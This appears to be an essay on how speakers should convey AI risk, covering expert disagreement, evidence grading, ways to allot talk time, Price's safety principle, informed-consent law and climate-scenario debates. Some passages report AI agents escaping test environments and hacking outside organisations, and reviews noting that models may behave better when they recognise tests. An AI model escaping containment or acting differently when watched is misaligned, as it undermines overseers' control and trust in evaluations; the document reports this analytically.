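A producer who wants a balanced programme on the risk of extinction from AI might invite one expert from each side. Two obvious candidates, both mentioned by Field, are Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero. Viewers would hear two real positions but learn nothing about the views in between, which include those of most researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The median estimate in that survey was 5%. Viewers would probably conclude either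 that the chance is about even or that experts have no idea.

Giving each side time in proportion to its number of experts looks fairer, but the producer has to decide which survey question to use and who counts as an expert. In a ten-minute segment based on Field's numbers, the worried side gets nearly eight minutes if she counts the people who think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If she counts the people who think the risks are overstated, the sceptics get more than four. If only safety researchers count as experts on safety, the sceptics get almost nothing, since that group's average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 among academics. One objection is that people who choose a career in AI safety are bound to think it matters. The same is true of vaccine researchers, but they can support their view with evidence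 from trials.

Headcounts also treat each opinion as separate evidence, even though many experts have read the same few books and gone to the same kind of meetings, as many in the 2022 extinction tournament had.

Sometimes the two sides hold compatible views. In September 2026, UW News' *Q&A* (2026) interviewed five University of Washington researchers. OpenAI had just reported that its AI agents had escaped a training environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had reported that its own agents had hacked outside organisations. Franziska Roesner, a professor of computer science, found this "somewhat alarming" because companies were building complex systems without standard safeguards, not because of any runaway AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor, was a little suspicious of the timing but still found the behaviour concerning. Noah Smith, another computer scientist, said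 too little was known about the test conditions to judge the broader risk. Chirag Shah, of the university's Information School, half agreed with critics who say the companies spread fear to distract people from present harms, but he also agreed with Hinton about the security threat and thought both views could be true.

None of the four thought the incidents were harmless, but they disagreed about the cause and about how much the incidents proved. Their views hardly fit a debate between believers and sceptics, and describing the disagreement is more useful to an audience than giving a score. A speaker can do that in a sentence or two: "Most of the researchers I'd trust on this think the hacks were worrying. They disagree about whether the fault lies in the AI or in careless engineering."

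### How the International AI Safety Report marks its doubts

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, had to describe such disagreements on behalf of more than 100 contributors. Some, like Hinton, are well known for worrying about AI, while others, including Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Kapoor, one of the writers, are sceptical of extinction estimates. More than 30 countries and international bodies nominated members of the advisory panel. The report is cautious, as one would expect of a text that all these people can accept.

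The evidence is uneven, according to the introduction. Harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security now have robust evidence behind them, while the case for some future dangers relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Later sections identify specific gaps. The harm from scams, for instance, is described as well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. A speaker can briefly make the same distinction by saying, "We know it happens, we don't know how often."

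The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its effects arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench a useless rule, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Explaining this dilemma helps experts report that evidence is weak without seeming to advise doing nothing.

They are less precise about likelihood and disagreement. Their introduction and summary don't define a scale like the IPCC's. They say it is plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue or speed up dramatically, without saying which is most probable. On jobs, they write that some economists expect new work to make up for lost jobs and that others expect much lower employment and wages. A reader can't tell whether the economists are evenly split or whether one group is ten times the size of the other. This is a mild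 form of the fault in the newspapers of the 1990s, though there may be no count of economists on each side to report.

The date of the evidence also matters. The paper used evidence published before December 2025 and said that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Since then, agents have broken out of test environments at two companies. The companies regained control, so the incidents don't contradict the paper, but a speaker who quotes its statement about "current systems" in late 2026 is describing older ones.

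Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting and safety, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), and says even that is generous. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether a model has good aims or has only learned to do well on the tests. If she's right, reassuring test results about this danger deserve the same "low quality" label as alarming ones.

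Put together, these sources allow a speaker to grade a few claims about AI.

| Claim | How likely | Evidence | Where experts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI support finds more breast cancers at screening | Has happened, in one trial | Strong: a randomised trial of about 106,000 women | Whether finding them saves lives |
| Criminals use AI for scams | Happening now | Strong that it happens, weak on how often | How large the problem is |
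| AI will greatly reduce employment | Disputed | Early: no effect on the total so far, some signs of harm to young workers in exposed jobs | Whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones |
| AI will cause human extinction | Informed estimates run from well under 1% to far above 10% | Weak: theory, modelling and laboratory studies | The size of the risk, far more than whether to study it |

Going through all four columns aloud for every claim would be tedious. A speaker could do so for the two or three claims that matter most to her conclusion, and for the rest say only whether the evidence is strong or weak.

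### A low risk and a weak method

It is harder to report a conclusion that seems right but rests on a method too weak to establish it. Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are an example. In August 2026 the company published an assessment of the danger from its own models up to July. One part covered misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses verbal probabilities. It rates severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice as "very unlikely" and gives four arguments for this. Two of them support a rating of "unlikely", and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

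Four weak arguments can make a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a claim even odds, and that each argument alone would lower its probability to 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Four independent arguments would together lower it to odds of 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. If all four share a flaw, they may count for little more than one, and the probability would stay near 25%. One possible shared flaw is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations and notes that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

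Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the assessment for the research organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that the company left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

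Accurate quotes from METR's review could support two opposite headlines, "Independent experts agree AI risk is low" and "Independent experts call AI safety report inadequate". Mowshowitz (2026) includes both findings in one section heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing in effect that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

METR has separated its conclusions from its confidence in this way several times. In March, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less sure if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is useful to disclose because the reassurance came partly from outside the report under review. In May, METR (2026) judged that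 another Anthropic report, on the danger of AI automating research, didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A one-word rating can also hide a loss of confidence. A commentary on the August assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, because the models now do so well on its best tests that the scores no longer show how capable they are.

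The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions didn't change. A speaker can still summarize the review in two sentences: "Outside reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's July models was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that kind of damage. They also thought the company's methods weren't good enough to rule the danger out."

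The word "July" needs to stay in because a judgment based on what the models couldn't yet do is weak evidence about more capable ones, however carefully the reviewers made it.

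## What "in proportion" can mean

Speakers often hear that they should cover the benefits and harms of AI "in proportion". Hardly anyone would disagree, partly because the advice leaves out what the time should be proportional to. A speaker who has graded the evidence for each of her claims could follow it by spending either 41 seconds of a twenty-minute talk or nearly the whole talk on the worst outcome.

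### One talk divided five ways

Suppose she has three outcomes to cover. A common benefit has a probability of 80% and a size of 10, a common harm has a probability of 60% and a size of 10, and an extreme harm has a probability of 5% and a size of 10,000. The numbers are invented, and the sizes are in arbitrary units. The table shows how five different rules would divide her twenty minutes.

| Rule | Common benefit | Common harm | Extreme harm |
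|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 6 min 40 s | 6 min 40 s | 6 min 40 s |
| Time by probability | 11 min 2 s | 8 min 17 s | 41 s |
| Time by expected value | 19 s | 14 s | 19 min 27 s |
| Time by strength of evidence | 10 min | 6 min 40 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Time by what the audience's decision depends on | varies | varies | varies |

The main attraction of equal time is that it needs no estimates. But the result depends on how she lists the topics. If she splits the common harm into fraud and lost jobs, harms get 15 minutes instead of 13 minutes 20 seconds, though the risks are the same. If she keeps the original two harms but splits the time equally between benefits and harms, the benefit gets ten minutes and each harm gets five.

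To divide the talk according to probability, she adds 80, 60 and 5 to get 145 and gives the extreme harm 5/145 of the time, or 41 seconds. This ignores the size of each outcome, so a 5% chance of a slightly annoying app would get as much time as a 5% chance of human extinction. The rule works fairly well when the outcomes are about equally bad, as with a list of mild side effects. Splitting a harm into parts also gets it more time. If she replaced the common harm with two harms of size 5, each with a probability of 60%, they would get 11 minutes 42 seconds between them, though together they are no worse than the original.

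Dividing the talk by expected value takes into account the size of each outcome as well as its probability. The three outcomes now have values of 8, 6 and 500, so the extreme harm gets 500/514 of the talk and the two probable outcomes share the remaining 33 seconds.

The result also depends heavily on the probability of the extreme harm, which is disputed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the sceptics' final median was 0.12%, which gives the extreme harm 46% of the talk. The worried group's final median was 20%, which gives it 99%. The size of the harm is no more certain. If the speaker counts future generations and raises it from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the extreme harm gets 99% of the talk even at the sceptics' 0.12%.

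Now suppose she adds an extreme benefit, such as an end to most disease, with the same size of 10,000 and the same probability of 5%. The extreme harm drops from 19 minutes 27 seconds to 9 minutes 52 seconds, the extreme benefit gets the same, and the two common outcomes share about 15 seconds. Her talk is now almost the same as that of the speaker who gives ten minutes to benefits and ten to harms without calculating anything, and its halves are equal only because she made up the same size and probability for both extremes.

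Even with perfect numbers, expected value would be a poor guide to how long experts should spend on each outcome, because it measures how much an outcome matters, not how long it takes to explain. An audience might learn in the first minute on extinction what could happen and how likely various people think it is, but they will probably learn very little in the nineteenth.

The strength of the evidence should decide how confidently a speaker talks about something, but it is a bad way to divide the time, even if it probably comes naturally to scientists. In the table, the evidence scores 3 for the common benefit, 2 for the common harm and 1 for the extreme harm, though other scores would be just as defensible. Evidence about an extreme harm is weak mainly because nobody can run the trial. Dividing the time this way would give the harm less time because it is hard to study, which doesn't make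 it unlikely or unimportant. Weak evidence also takes longer to explain. The results of the Swedish screening trial fit into four sentences, but explaining why informed people's estimates of the chance of extinction run from well under 1% to far above 10% takes much longer.

The speaker can't work out what the last rule requires until she knows what her listeners are deciding. Before that, she needs to know which unlikely outcomes the talk must include.

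### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that people who talk about AI in public often forget a basic rule of safety, which is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan for this rule as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and suggested his title.

Price mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called stories about existential risk fearmongering. He says that *Nature* can't have had the expertise to dismiss such warnings with the certainty that a danger of this size requires, though he doesn't say that the warnings are right.

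The rule deliberately puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to set the danger aside, because wrongly dismissing an AI catastrophe would be worse than a false alarm. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

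Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on the risk that would be acceptable from a technology that could threaten the human species. There are about 100,000 flights a day, and if about three a year end in a serious accident, the rate is roughly one accident per 10 million flights.

The comparison is loose, as he admits. Other planes keep flying after a crash, and nobody has said what counts as a "flight" in AI, which could be the release of one model, a year or the whole century. By Price's own principle, the limit should also be much lower than aviation's, since a plane crash kills hundreds of people, not eight billion. But the gap is so wide that these problems hardly matter. The sceptics' 0.12% is 12,000 times as high as 1 in 10 million. The only estimates quoted so far that fall below 1 in 10 million are Jensen Huang's 0%, which was for 2030,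 and the 1 in 30 million that college graduates gave after reading about lightning and presidents.

Price argues that the probabilities for AI, which rest on judgment, differ only in degree from the statistics available for aviation. Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, nobody had run large trials of the seals that failed, but the engineers who supplied them had warned that cold weather made a launch too dangerous. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards put the real figure at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was a good one. Price thinks people have to work with such rough estimates whenever they can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing is also a choice.

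This is fair, though the shuttle engineers knew far more about their subject than anyone knows about superintelligence. They had designed the part, which had already flown many times, and had seen it damaged. Price accepts that the link between the experts and the danger is less direct for AI. His argument shows that soft probabilities can be good enough to act on, but it doesn't show that these ones are.

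### Pascal's mugging

The other objection, called Pascal's mugging, is that anyone who simply multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability can be exploited with large promises. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability he puts on the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

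The same trick would ruin a talk. If someone claims a one in a billion chance of a harm of size one trillion, its expected value is 1,000, and the speaker from the invented example would have to give it more than thirteen of her twenty minutes. If she objected that the probability was too high, the person could claim a much larger harm.

Price imagines NASA's managers complaining that under his principle they could never launch. He thinks the objection is reasonable and that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he doesn't think the objection applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

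This reply relies on the same soft estimates he has just defended, so it won't persuade a critic who thinks they are made up. It still seems right in this case, because the mugger's trick works only with probabilities too small for anyone to check or even imagine. The 0.12% estimate came from sceptics who had spent weeks arguing that the danger was exaggerated, and it is about 1 in 800, the sort of chance that people insure their houses against. Price doesn't say how small a probability must be to count as "tiny", and perhaps nobody could set that threshold.

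### A bar or a share of the time

Price says that his principle has implications for how people should allocate time and resources in managing risks, but he never says how much time a risk should get. The principle sets a bar that a risk either clears or doesn't. Suppose the extreme harm in the invented talk had a probability of exactly 1 in 10 million. Dividing the talk by expected value would give that harm less than a tenth of a second. A speaker who thinks a risk belongs in the talk has to give it longer than that, so speakers can use the principle to decide whether to include a risk, but they need another way to decide how long to spend on it.

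Passengers on a plane spend a few minutes hearing about an accident that almost none of them will ever experience. The safety briefing lasts as long as it takes to explain where the exits are and how to put on the mask, regardless of how likely a crash is or how many people it would kill.

Price applies the principle only to harms, but for deciding what to mention, it seems to work just as well for benefits. The larger a possible benefit, the lower its probability must be before anyone can ignore it. If AI could cure a fatal disease and nobody builds it, the people it would have cured still die. A listener asked to support a ban needs to hear about a 5% chance of ending most disease as well as a 5% chance of ending humanity.

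There are better reasons to treat risks and benefits differently when deciding what to do. A society that postpones a benefit can usually still have it later, though people who die in the meantime can't. Extinction is permanent and would also cancel every other benefit. A speaker can make these arguments about how to act after she has mentioned both. Pascal's mugger promised a reward, so the same caution applies to extreme claims about benefits. A founder who says that AI will cure every disease and end poverty should face the same questions about expertise as someone who says it will kill everyone.

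### Material risk in consent law

Courts have dealt with a smaller version of this problem for decades, because patients sue doctors for not mentioning an unlikely harm that then happened. Rebecca Brown's rule that a doctor must disclose every material risk comes from these cases.

In 1959 a nineteen-year-old FBI typist with back pain had spinal surgery. The next day he fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he was paralysed from the waist down. His surgeon, William Spence, testified that paralysis could be expected in about 1% of such operations even without a fall. Spence hadn't mentioned this risk because he thought it might put patients off surgery they needed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that a jury should decide whether he should have disclosed it.

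The court's test was whether the risk would probably matter to a sensible patient deciding about the treatment in the same situation. It rejected medical custom as the standard because the decision belonged to the patient. It drew no line between significant and insignificant risks, but said that a risk's importance depends on both how often the harm happens and how bad it is, so even a very small chance of death or serious disability may count.

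The High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992) concerned a much rarer harm. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since childhood, and a surgeon, Christopher Rogers, offered to operate on it. Afterwards she developed an inflammation that also destroyed the sight of her good eye. This happens about once in 14,000 such operations, and Rogers said it hadn't occurred to him to mention it. Other complications were more common, but only this one could leave her blind in both eyes. She had questioned him "incessantly" beforehand and had even asked whether something could cover her good eye during the operation. The court found that he should have warned her. It added a second part to the test, under which a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would think it significant.

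The UK Supreme Court adopted essentially the same test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't tell her about this risk, because even when the shoulders get stuck, the chance of serious harm to the baby is very small, about 0.2% for an injury to the nerves of the arm and less than 0.1% for cerebral palsy or death. Her baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy.

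The Scottish courts had looked at the small figures and sided with the doctor. The UK Supreme Court thought any woman would want to know about the emergency itself, which can be dangerous and traumatic for the mother, especially when she could have a caesarean section with very little risk. It held that whether a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages" and also depends on the kind of harm, its effect on the patient's life, how much she wants the benefits of the treatment, and the alternatives.

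Two more American cases show that the percentage alone does little to settle whether a risk must be disclosed. In *Henderson v. Milobsky* (1978), a man had lost feeling in a patch of skin about half an inch square below his lip after a dentist removed a wisdom tooth. The D.C. Circuit, which had also decided *Canterbury*, said that no sensible juror could think this risk important enough to require a warning. The Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968) was a product law case, not a consent case. Glynn Davis, aged 39, took a polio vaccine at a public clinic in Montana, caught polio from it and lost the use of his legs. The manufacturer argued that a risk below one in a million was too small to matter. The court disagreed, because an adult's risk of catching polio naturally was about as small, so Davis had a real choice to make.

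| Harm nobody mentioned | How often it happened | Did the patient need to hear about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Baby's shoulders stuck during birth | 9–10 in 100 | Yes |
| Paralysis after back surgery | about 1 in 100 | A jury could say so |
| Blindness in the remaining good eye | about 1 in 14,000 | Yes |
| Permanent numbness in a small patch of the face | less than 1 in 100,000 | No |
| Polio from a vaccine | less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |

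The manufacturer had to warn people about polio from the vaccine, the rarest of the five risks, while the dentist did not have to warn about the numb patch of skin, which might have been ten times more common. A speaker who leaves out extinction because "it's under 1%" is therefore using a rule that these courts considered and rejected.

The judges didn't require doctors to mention everything either. Merz (1991) notes in *An Empirical Analysis of the Medical Informed Consent Doctrine* that a medical society once listed 156 known risks of the kind of spinal operation that Spence performed. The UK Supreme Court said that a doctor doesn't do her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information". The General Medical Council's current rules for British doctors, *Decision making and consent*, say that it wouldn't be reasonable to go through every possible risk, but that doctors should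 usually mention any serious harm, however unlikely. Doctors should also mention benefits that the patient would consider significant, but the rules use the words "however unlikely" only for harms.

These rules leave much unclear. Merz reports that some courts and commentators would require doctors to disclose any risk of death or paralysis, however rare, and that one commentator read the cases as setting a threshold of 1%, which Merz thought premature at best. He concluded from the cases that it is hard to tell what a doctor must disclose. Speakers on AI will find it no easier, but a rule that is unclear in borderline cases can still be clear in others, and human extinction is hardly a borderline kind of harm.

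An audience can't refuse AI the way a patient can refuse an operation. But listeners still decide things like how to vote, what to study and which tools to use at work, and they can't decide properly without hearing about the risks and benefits that would matter to them.

Montgomery's doctor didn't mention the danger because she thought that most women would then ask for a caesarean, and that this wasn't in their interests. The court took this as evidence that the risk was material. It told doctors who prefer one option to explain why, after making sure that the patient knows the case for and against each. A speaker who leaves out the danger of extinction for fear that people will turn against useful technology, or the hope of cures for fear that they will oppose a ban, is likewise admitting that the fact would change their minds.

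In response to the complaint that doctors don't have time for such discussions, the UK Supreme Court also said that the law has to oblige even hurried doctors to pause. A speaker can mention an extreme risk in about half a minute, as the sample statement about Hubinger's estimate shows. The legal rule doesn't cover how to divide the rest of a twenty-minute talk.

### What the decision depends on

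The fifth rule gives the most time to whatever could change the audience's decision. Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, which is how much better off someone would expect to be if they could learn a fact before choosing.

Value of information = E[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ E[U(a, s)]

Here *a* is an option, *s* is the fact the person is unsure about, *U* is how good the result would be, and *E* is the expected value over the possible values of *s*. The term before the minus sign describes someone who learns *s* and then picks the best option, and the term after it describes someone who doesn't learn *s* and picks the option that is best on average. If the same option is best whatever *s* is, the two terms are equal and the information has no value for that decision.

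Suppose the audience is considering a rule that would halve the extreme harm in the invented talk. If the harm has a probability *p* and a size of 10,000, the expected harm is 10,000*p*, and the rule prevents 5,000*p* of it. If the rule costs 5, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.1%. If it costs 200, it is worthwhile only when *p* is above 4%.

| | If the probability is 0.12% | If the probability is 20% |
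|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | 6 | 1,000 |
| Net gain from a rule costing 5 | +1 | +995 |
| Net gain from a rule costing 200 | −194 | +800 |

The sceptics' and the worried group's estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, but both groups should support the cheap rule, though they should disagree about the expensive one.

The formula shows how much their disagreement matters. Suppose a listener thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right. She would adopt the cheap rule whichever is right, so finding out is worth nothing to her. Adopting the expensive rule without knowing would gain her 303 on average (half of 800, minus half of 194). If she could find out first, she would adopt it only when the probability was 20%, and her average gain would be 400. Finding out would therefore be worth 97 to her, about twelve times the expected value of the whole common benefit.

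A speaker discussing the cheap rule can therefore deal with the dispute in one sentence, such as "even the sceptics' estimate is high enough to justify this", and spend the time she saves on questions that could still change the answer. At a probability of 0.12%, the rule is only just worthwhile, and it would stop being worthwhile if it removed less than about 42% of the danger instead of half. At 20%, it would be worthwhile even if it removed a quarter of one per cent. So a sceptical audience mostly needs to hear whether the rule would work. If the audience is discussing the expensive rule, the speaker should spend most of her time on why informed people disagree about the probability.

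A rule that took away only ordinary conveniences could not cause a loss of 200, because the common benefit is worth only 8. A long halt to AI development could, if it delayed or prevented something enormous. An extreme benefit with a size of 10,000 and a probability of 5% has an expected value of 500, so a halt that gave up 40% of it would lose 200.

But the probability of the extreme benefit is as disputed as that of the harm. If it is *q*, the halt forgoes an expected benefit of 4,000*q* and prevents an expected harm of 5,000*p*, so it is worthwhile when *p* is more than 0.8 times *q*. Someone who puts both at 20% should support the halt, and so should someone who puts both at 0.12%. Someone who puts the disaster at 5% and the cures at 20% should oppose it. In this simplified case, the decision depends only on the ratio of the two estimates, and people hardly ever quote the one for the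 benefit. A speaker who argues for or against a halt and gives only a p(doom) has left out an estimate that the decision depends on.

All these thresholds depend on the invented size of the extreme harm. If that size were 1,000 instead of 10,000, the cheap rule would be justified only if the probability were above 1%, and the sceptics should reject it. A speaker can't avoid this by choosing better units, but she can say that the conclusion depends on how much worse than ordinary harms the listener thinks extinction would be, and that she has no special authority on this question of values.

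The formula also assumes that the listener could learn the real probability of extinction, which no speaker can tell her. A talk can only give her reasons to move towards one estimate or the other, so it is worth less than 97, and perhaps much less if the speaker has nothing new to say. This lower value is a good reason to give a shorter talk or choose another topic.

Different audiences make different decisions. Hospital managers deciding whether to buy a program that reads scans need to know about missed tumours, false alarms and costs. Their purchase will hardly affect the chance of human extinction, so the dispute between estimates of 0.12% and 20% matters very little to them. But it may be the most useful part of the talk for members of parliament voting on a halt.

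A speaker could abuse this freedom by choosing a decision that suits her. If she asks only whether companies should report accidents, she can avoid discussing whether they should build the systems at all. She should say which decision she has in mind and list the real options, including doing nothing, which the GMC also tells doctors to discuss with patients.

The value of information also doesn't account for the fact that people sometimes want to know things they can't act on. Many patients, for example, want to hear a diagnosis even when no treatment will change it. The legal test is the better guide for such facts, since a reasonable person can attach significance to a danger without being able to do much about it. A speaker can combine the two by using the test of material risk, or Price's principle, to decide which outcomes she must include, giving each the half-minute or so it takes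 to understand, and spending the rest of her time where a listener's decision could still change.

### Who bears the harms and who gets the benefits

All of these calculations combine benefits and harms as though they happened to one person. In the invented talk, the common benefit is worth 8 and the common harm 6, which leaves a net gain of 2. If the same people get both, most of them would probably accept the trade. But if the benefit is cheaper software for everyone and the harm is fewer job offers for 22-year-olds, the 22-year-olds don't experience a net gain of 2.

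Davis's polio vaccine is a real example. In 1962 American officials expected about 7.6 cases of paralytic polio per million people under 20, but only about 0.9 per million people 20 and older. The vaccine's risk fell almost entirely on adults. Vaccinating them as well might help stop the disease from spreading, and the total benefit could easily exceed the total risk. But an adult like Davis accepted a risk about as large as the one he escaped, and much of the benefit went to children.

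The government's advisers had recommended months earlier that adults take this vaccine only with full knowledge of its risk. The posters at the clinics urged people to "KO Polio" and didn't mention any danger. Davis testified that the campaign had convinced him it was his civic duty to take part. He had two young children, so he might well have agreed even if someone had told him about the risk, but the Ninth Circuit thought the choice should have been his.

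Speakers on AI often sound like those posters. "AI will benefit humanity" and "society will have to adapt" both describe totals and leave out who will benefit and who will have to adapt. A company may save money with the same program that makes a trainee lose her first job. Extinction would affect everybody, including people who never used AI and had no say in building it, while the first cures might reach only patients who could pay for them.

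Some people also have much more to gain than others who face the same odds. A dying man of seventy might accept a 5% chance of disaster for a good chance of a cure, while his healthy granddaughter would have good reason to refuse. A single number combining their answers would describe neither of them.

A speaker can name the people each figure describes, usually in a few words, without deciding how to weigh one group against another. She probably shouldn't make that decision for the audience. On a halt to AI development, for example, she might say, "It would protect everyone from a danger whose size experts dispute. It would do the most harm to people who are already ill and waiting for a treatment that AI might have found."

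## How other fields speak about unlikely disasters

An expert who decides to include an extreme risk in a talk still has to describe it to people who mostly want to know whether to worry. Climate scientists, seismologists and astronomers have all had to do this with unlikely disasters. Many climate researchers presented a worst case as the normal one. Italian officials told a frightened city that it was safe. Astronomers published an asteroid's impact probability, which more than doubled in three weeks and then fell almost to zero, as they had said it might.

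### A worst case called "business as usual"

In 2011 researchers published RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions for climate modellers to use. It assumed that countries would adopt no climate policies and would burn about five times as much coal by 2100. Global emissions had just grown by 30% in ten years, so this didn't seem far-fetched. But the researchers had chosen RCP8.5 to represent the high end of the no-policy scenarios then available, at about the 90th percentile. Many users nonetheless began to call it "business as usual". *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) partly blames this on poor communication between the people who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

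Most readers would take that label as a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts, but a scenario at the 90th percentile isn't a forecast. It doesn't have a 10% probability either, because nobody drew the scenarios at random from all possible futures. Detlef van Vuuren, who has led much of the work on emissions scenarios, said of RCP8.5, "It's never been a likely outcome" (quoted in McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather 2026, *Factcheck*).

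### Too little attention to catastrophe, or too much

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that climate science was neglecting the worst outcomes. They called the question of whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction "dangerously underexplored". They cited text analyses showing that warming of 3°C or more received less coverage in IPCC reports than its likelihood justified. They blamed a culture of caution among scientists, the difficulty of modelling how one crisis sets off another, and international targets that encourage scientists to study warming of 1.5°C and 2°C.

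Their argument resembles Price's principle that the worse an outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. A government that can't estimate how likely the results of its options are may want to compare the worst result of each, which it can't do if nobody has studied those results.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophes but thought catastrophes already received plenty of attention. Roughly half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's two most recent reports on the impacts of climate change were of RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, both of which Burgess and his co-authors considered implausible. They thought a more realistic high-end scenario would bring 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming by 2100 and cost about 2% to 15% of that year's world output. Even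 in a pessimistic economic projection, income per person would more than double in most countries.

The letter also argues that apocalyptic forecasts can do harm. Predictions of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion programmes in several countries, and the letter puts the number of coerced abortions under China's one-child policy at up to 100 million. In 2021 the Sri Lankan government, worried about pollution, suddenly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis.

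Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that counting scenario names doesn't measure how much catastrophe has been studied. That seems right. A paper on maize yields under RCP8.5 adds to the count, but it may not cover what happens to a country that can't feed itself. They also pointed out that these scenarios describe only what people emit, so lower emissions could still lead to very high temperatures if the Earth responds more strongly than expected. On coercion, they noted that research on nuclear winter had helped the movement for disarmament, and that false comfort can lead to dangerous policies too.

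Another of their arguments is weaker than it looks. They list five places where things could go wrong, from emissions to the way societies respond, and calculate that if each had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of one would still be about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%). But the 99% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that a failure in any one place is enough to cause a catastrophe. If all five had to fail, the chance would be one in ten billion.

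### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, call the culture of caution that Kemp and colleagues mentioned "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed comparisons of past projections with what later happened, and found that the IPCC had projected too little change more often than too much. In 2001, for example, it projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year on average, while the actual rise between 1993 and 2006 was 3.3 mm a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the models in the 2007 report. But the IPCC's first report projected more warming than occurred.

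Brysse and colleagues think scientists value restraint so highly that they demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for unsurprising ones. They suggest that scientists may also fear attacks like those on Stephen Schneider, whose critics repeatedly quoted a statement of his without its last line.

Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that their review covers only a small share of climate projections. They also counted it as a sign of underestimation that carbon dioxide emissions were keeping up with the highest scenarios, but the growth in emissions has since flattened. So scientists in one field seem to have understated how fast the ice would melt and overstated how much coal people would burn. A speaker who wonders whether AI experts are alarmist should probably ask about each part of their forecasts separately.

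### The end of the high-emission scenario

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (April 2026) that the emission levels of the SSP5-8.5 scenario "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. According to Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), the new "high" scenario has about half the carbon dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5 between 2024 and 2100 and leads to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.7°C.

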